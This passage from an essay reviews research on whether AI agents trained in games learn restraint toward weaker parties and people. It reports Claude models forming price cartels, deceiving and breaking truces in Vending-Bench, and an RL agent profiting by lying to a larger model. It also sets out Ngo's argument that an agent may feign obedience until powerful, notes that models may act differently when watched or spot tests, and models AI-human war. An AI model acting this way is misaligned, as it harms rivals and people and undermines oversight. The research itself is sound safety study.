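GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in games with no deadline. It announced moderate actions and then took them, and its opponents came to rate its resolve as highly credible. But they predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against the other models, although it had the larger nuclear force.

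GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to the brink of all-out war. Some opponents had relied on its record of restraint until the turn it struck. This resembles the behavior of Grafen's desperate animals, since a player that will lose for good at the deadline has little left to protect.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that holds until the pressure is high enough, but notes that no one outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so the comparison between them is loose. Some prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which encouraged aggression.

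These games are better evidence about deterrence than about mercy. One state had better technology and the other a stronger conventional army, so neither was clearly weaker. Still, pressing a model that never concedes would be dangerous for a stronger model, and restraint toward a rival that exploits it is unlikely to last.

### Newer models and unequal bargains

Markets are a milder test because a stronger agent can use its advantage without destroying anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, language models bought and sold real belongings on people's behalf. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, four versions of the market ran at once. In two of them, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal odds. People represented by Opus got better deals.

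Capability is only one source of bargaining power. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated buyers and sellers, differences in capability shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points, and differences in patience by about 35. A less capable but more patient agent may therefore do well against a more capable one.

Several generations of Claude have played Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which rival agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and sold stock to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the newer model formed fewer cartels, showed none of the earlier deception, and had worse business results.

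The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

Newer models have not become steadily gentler toward rivals in trouble, but the evidence is thin. Nobody assigned one agent to be the weaker party, and the most informative cases are single incidents, which don't show how often a stronger agent spared a struggling one.

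### What partners and tuning change

Some models spare a partner that never retaliates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one that always defected. Cooperating with the first partner was restraint, because defecting would have earned them more. But like a Retaliator facing a Mouse, a model that always cooperates doesn't find out that it could defect without retaliation.

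This responsiveness can also hurt a less capable partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models that always cooperated with one another fell into mutual defection when they met a small model. The small model's defections caused this, not its size, so an agent that defects because it plays badly gets the same response as one that defects for gain.

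Tuning may reduce cooperation as well as encourage it. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after learning from text alone, after further training on example answers, and after a final stage that rewarded preferred or correct answers. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a shared-resource game where they could see up to 40 past rounds, models from the first stage held back in 62 to 68% of their choices, and models from the final stage in 20 to 26%.

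The text-only models were not necessarily kinder, because some of their apparent restraint may just be indifference to the payoffs, which tuning then reduced. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 53 to 54% of the time, which is close to chance, however much cooperation benefited the others. Liu and colleagues also found that models given the same history chose differently depending on whether the prompt described a final round or a possible future, so GPT-4o's king is not unusual in responding to whether more rounds may follow.

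### Language models trained in games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in two-player games. When each agent learned only from its own reward, models from all three families became greedy. Models that started out fairly cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lost that tendency during training.

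In a new game called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the hands determine which player values each coin at 10 that round and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages before making their claims. If the player who values the coins more always gets them, each player averages 50 per round. The trained agents told each other their hands honestly but then both claimed every coin, so each averaged 27.5.

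Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, against GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion. The larger model could not learn during the experiment and ran at a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to profit at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed the coins by writing that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. In both this experiment and the frozen-agent experiment by Weis and colleagues, the agent that could keep learning was the stronger party.

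A different training method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that reciprocate. An agent becomes more likely to help its partner when it has recently been doing well, and more likely to hurt its partner when it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way mostly cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to exploit one of them, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

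The weaker party in these games is a partner that always cooperates. The table gives average earnings per round when this partner played with a greedy agent or a reciprocating one. In the second game, the players divide several kinds of items without exchanging messages.

| Game | Agent | Agent earns | Cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust-and-Split** | Greedy | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| **Trust-and-Split** | Reciprocating | 44.9 | 37.1 |
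| **Dividing items** | Greedy | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| **Dividing items** | Reciprocating | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The reciprocating agents left the cooperator much more than the greedy ones did, but they still took advantage of it. Two full cooperators would earn about 128 each in the item game, so a reciprocating agent gained about 6 by taking more than its share, and its partner lost about 25. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which could explain part of this gap. If both did so in the item game, the other six agents would still have earned more than their partners, averaging about 131 to their partners' 114.

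Such a partner never retaliates, so the retaliation condition gave these agents no reason to spare it. They probably left as much as they did because they had trained with copies and earlier versions of themselves, which did retaliate.

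## Whether restraint learned in training would extend to people

The reciprocating agents that Piche and colleagues trained partly spared a partner that never retaliated. If a habit learned among agents that can hit back carries over to one that doesn't, it might carry over to people too. Set out in full, this hopeful argument has five premises:

1. Developers can arrange training so that a strong agent does better by sparing weaker ones.
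2. Agents trained this way learn to spare them.
3. They learn this as a general disposition, and not only as a response to the costs they met in training.
4. The disposition covers people.
5. It survives when the agent is far stronger than people and knows it.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. If any premise is false, people might still be safe, but for some reason other than restraint learned in training.

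### Arranging the training and learning from it

A very weak agent cannot deter a strong one, but developers could build a simulation that protects it in other ways. Simulated bystanders could fine attackers, or the reward could account for the victim's losses. Agents could also take turns in the strong role, as in the proposal to train agents among others of mixed ability.

It is unclear whether developers would choose rewards that protect weak agents. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), an informal forum post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects developers who train a general intelligence among other agents to choose rewards that stimulate competition and cooperation, such as rewards for gathering virtual food. They would do this because they want the agents to acquire general skills, not because they care about the food. Rewards chosen to develop general skills would protect weak agents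 only by accident.

Agents may also fail to learn restraint that would benefit them. This happened when Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning. Advantage Alignment did produce reciprocity, but it requires information during training about how well the other agent is doing. This information is easy to get in a simulation, and the trained agent plays without it.

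Weis and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary training, because large general-purpose models already adapt to what they see within a single task and train on varied tasks and behaviour. In their experiments, these two conditions led agents to cooperate. But the agents came to cooperate by extorting each other, so the method does not help a party that cannot extort others.

### More than a response to costs

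An agent that spares weaker agents because taking from them lowered its reward in training may have learned to spare the weak, or only to avoid taking when it lowers its reward. The two rules produce the same behaviour as long as taking lowers the agent's reward. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to put the trained agent in a new setting where taking doesn't lower its reward, and see whether it still holds back.

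Cooperative habits learned in one setting can carry over to another. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B on examples of a larger model playing the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. They kept only examples that chose cooperation and justified it by the common good, and discarded those that reasoned about retaliation. They then put 100 copies of the fine-tuned model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents must trade sugar and spice with their neighbours to survive. The copies had never trained on Sugarscape and were instructed to be exploiters. They completed trades in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for unmodified copies with the same instructions. Old age rather than starvation caused 85% of deaths among the fine-tuned copies, compared with 13% among the unmodified ones.

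This is a large effect in a very different environment, but it provides little evidence about restraint toward weaker parties. All 100 agents had the same training, and each needed what some of its neighbours had. They also remembered who had cheated them, so cheating had consequences for the cheater. The model had copied examples of cooperation, whereas the hopeful argument is about agents that discover restraint through reward.

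Two other studies used explicit moral rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma carried some of the moral strategies they had learned over to other simple games. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports a wider transfer. Training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, cut harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. Only repeated public goods games, in which a whole group shares the benefit of each contribution, had this effect, while games in which pairs of agents reciprocate did not. If that limit applies more widely, it weakens the hopeful argument, because much of the restraint that self-interested agents have learned so far came from reciprocity between pairs.

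Harmful habits can also carry over to new situations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow, unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in other areas. An agent that learns to strip weak opponents of their resources in a game might generalise in the same way, so a simulation meant to teach restraint could, if it failed, do more harm than no simulation.

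Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, found that playing with altruists made no clear difference to how much language models later gave when playing with strangers. Groups of ten first played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each token contributed left the giver 0.7 worse off on balance and every other player 0.3 better off. Adding one or two programmed altruists that always gave everything stopped the models' contributions from declining. The models then played a single round with nine strangers. This is weak evidence about training, because the experiment did not change the models themselves, and each carried only a summary of its beliefs into the last game. Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 became unusually generous, relative to what it expected of others, when contributions were public and a fifth of the group were altruists. A test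 in which the agent knows it is being watched may therefore overstate its restraint.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games. The agents then earned 27.4% less in a public goods game with punishment. Punishment also reduces earnings, so the drop may not mean that the agents cooperated less, but the earlier games clearly did not help.

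The last round of a repeated game comes closer to testing restraint toward a weaker party, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives cooperation rates for each round of ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% until round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while people typically do so in 10 to 20%. The two models' overall cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma were much closer, at 56% for Gemini and 72% for Claude.

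Gemini evidently showed restraint because of what it stood to lose. Claude's restraint looks more like a disposition, though Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. There is also no evidence that this restraint came from training among other agents, so it shows that a model can have such a disposition, but not that multi-agent training would produce one.

### Shaping what agents want

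In his post, Ngo gives a reason to think that dispositions formed early in training will last. He compares training to human evolution, which gave people drives that a few years of education do not remove. An agent that spends most of its training competing with others would come to want whatever was useful in almost every situation, such as resources and allies. Suppose its developer then briefly trains it to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. The agent could stop wanting resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them is to act obediently until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the desire would mean undoing something training had reinforced for a very long time.

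He therefore wants developers to shape agents' motivations during the long competitive phase, especially the motivation to obey humans. The simulation would include human instructions, with large rewards for obeying them and large penalties for disobeying. Many of the instructions should go against what the agents already want, so that only obedience explains the reward. Agents would then be trained directly on how to respond to people, and developers wouldn't have to rely on them to class people with weaker agents. However, this would protect people only to the extent that they gave the right instructions.

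Commenters on the post objected that agents could learn obedience, too, as a means to something else. An agent that wants to survive would follow orders if the simulation killed those that didn't, but would lose that reason once it left the simulation. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that obedience would become a goal in itself if training for it began perhaps a fifth of the way through, when other motives were less settled, instead of in the last 1%.

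Today's language models learn from text first and play games later, if at all, which is a problem for restraint learned in games. Ngo's reasoning implies that such late training may only teach a model when to hide what it wants. Experiments by Piche and colleagues suggest that early habits are less fixed than he feared, since training in games removed the cooperative tendencies that some models started with. But later training could presumably remove restraint just as easily.

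### What marks a party as one to be spared

An agent that learns to spare weaker agents would extend that restraint to people only if it put them in the same category. The weaker agents in a simulation might all be slow, badly armed, or copies of the same model, and the agent could learn to respond to any of these features, only some of which people share.

Group membership is one mark that language models respond to. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two groups and had them share out points between two recipients, choosing from 13 splits in which giving one recipient more meant giving the other less. When the recipients came from different groups, agents favoured their own. The favouritism disappeared when agents learned that the other group was entirely human, but persisted when they were unsure whether its members really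 were human.

These models therefore treated humans better than they treated other outsiders. This treatment depends on recognising a human, which an agent dealing with strangers over a computer network often cannot do with certainty. The agents also had nothing to gain, so the experiment measured partiality rather than restraint.

An agent's beliefs about people may matter as much as whether it recognises them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The tasks were the same in every version, but some copies were trained on text that described users as mostly wanting to help other people, and some on text that described users as mostly wanting to exploit other people.

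The copies then played a trust game in which each had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times that amount and could return part of it. Each copy saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. In a variant, a random device with the same record determined how much was returned.

| The model had read about | Sent to a person | Sent when a device decided |
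|---|---|---|
| **Helpful users** | $4.3 | $5.4 |
| **Exploitative users** | $0.08 | $7.19 |

Reading about exploitative users made the model distrust people, rather than making it cautious about losing money in general. It also saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the game with a second model, OLMo, the copy that had read about exploitative users again sent less to a person than to a device, but the gap was much smaller ($1.5, compared with $3.5 for the first model).

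This is a particular danger for restraint built on reciprocity, because reciprocating agents also learn to punish exploiters. An agent that mistook ordinary people for exploiters could treat them harshly while still following the rule it had learned.

People would be even worse off if they could neither help nor harm the agent. A common objection in informal discussion is that multi-agent training mostly teaches reciprocity, which does not protect those who can never return a favor. One suggested remedy is to include such parties in the training, for instance as simulated animals. Their presence alone would probably make matters worse, because a self-interested agent would learn to take from them without retaliation, as the lone armed agent did in the commons game.

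Including parties that never repay the agent could be useful if the designer also attached a penalty to taking from them. The agent would then often gain by sparing such a party, and the prospect of repayment could not explain the reward. Ngo's unwelcome instructions are meant to separate obedience from other motives in the same way.

### While the two sides are comparable

An AI system in conflict with people might at first be no stronger than they are. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses this situation with the bargaining model of war. Two sides want a resource worth 1, and a war would destroy a share d of it. A side with a chance p of winning can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side can expect 0.4, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. Because war always destroys something, such a split always exists. It may still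 give the weaker side little, since a side with a one in ten chance of winning should accept anything above 0.08.

Goldstein, a philosopher, argues that people and AI systems could still fail to reach a deal. They might disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.7, each would expect 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the resource could give both that much.

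A shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a resource worth 1, and a war in the first round decides who gets both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 later. If people fight now, they can expect 0.56 per round, or 1.12 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI will later have to leave them only 0.08. Even if it gave them the entire resource in the first round, they would end up with 1.08, less than the 1.12 they could expect from war.

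The AI could promise people more in the second round, but by then nothing would force it to keep that promise. People might therefore attack first, or the AI might attack first because it expected them to. An AI with a lasting disposition to restraint would keep its promise, so in principle the disposition could prevent the war. People would have to be able to verify the disposition, though, and an AI that was only pretending to have it would make the same promise.

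A war can also be limited or total. In Goldstein's example, both sides get 0.4 if both limit themselves and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting oneself is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies get that confidence from focal points, which are limits that both sides recognise without negotiating them, such as a coastline or the line between conventional weapons and poison gas.

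Many limits on warfare work because they protect both sides. Each army spares the other's civilians partly to keep its own safe. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, in which case people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Tit-for-tat has the same problem, since it depends on each side being able to respond in kind.

Most of Goldstein's proposed remedies would keep people and AI systems comparable in strength or useful to each other. They include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, property rights that would let AI systems trade with people, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. He does not extend the analysis to systems dramatically stronger than people, noting that a strategic model of conflict does not apply to humans who step on anthills.

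### When the agent is far stronger

Optimists answer that very unequal parties in nature seldom set out to destroy each other. Some benefit each other. Geladas let Ethiopian wolves wander among them, and the wolves leave the young geladas alone, apparently because they find rodents more easily among the herd. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, because fighting would be more trouble than moving away. Most ignore each other, as people and plankton usually do. Optimists argue that greater capability need not change this, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction.

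These cases are evidence against the assumption that a stronger party must want to attack. But a stronger party can destroy a weaker one without paying any attention to it. People have wiped out many rainforest species without hostility, by clearing land for other purposes. Counting only the relationships that exist today also overstates how often weaker species survive alongside stronger ones, because it omits the species that stronger ones have already destroyed.

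Nor is capability neutral between avoidance and attack. Suppose a stronger agent wants a resource that a weaker one will fight to keep, and it could get the same thing elsewhere at an extra cost k. Going elsewhere brings V − k and fighting brings pV − (1 − p)C, so the agent leaves the weaker one alone only if

k < (1 − p)(V + C).

In the running example, the limit on k is 1.2 at p = 0.9, 0.12 at p = 0.99 and 0.012 at p = 0.999. Greater capability may well make alternatives easier, as the optimists say, but the weaker side stays safe only if k falls as fast as its chance of winning. Mutual benefit can also end. Bees are valuable to people because they are hard to replace, but a more capable species might find a replacement.

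Once nobody can stop a stronger party, a weaker party's safety depends on what the stronger one wants. The best argument that restraint would last is that an agent that truly wants weaker parties to be unharmed has no reason to stop wanting this as it grows stronger. Power would only make that goal easier to achieve. An agent that held back because harming others would leave it worse off, or because it thought its developers were testing it, would lose its reason as soon as it knew that nobody could stop it. The two kinds of agent could behave identically until then.

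Existing experiments offer only small-scale versions of the moment when restraint stops benefiting the stronger party. In the host-and-visitor simulations, the top-ranked agent dropped the group's convention as soon as fighting became the better choice, and in the shared-pool game SovSim, GPT-4o's king took most of the pool in the final round. Claude, by contrast, cooperated in last rounds, but a game partner that cannot respond for one round is very different from people who can never respond.

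Restraint would also have to hold in every agent powerful enough to do serious harm. Kumar and colleagues ran a shared-resource simulation with groups of five models. When one model in each group had read about exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within 12 simulated months. When that model was replaced by one that had read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups avoided exhausting it.

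Restraint would also have to last from one generation of models to the next. In the comparison of 25 models that included Claude and Gemini, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer who finds restraint in one model therefore has to test for it again in the next, and the newer model may be better at detecting tests.
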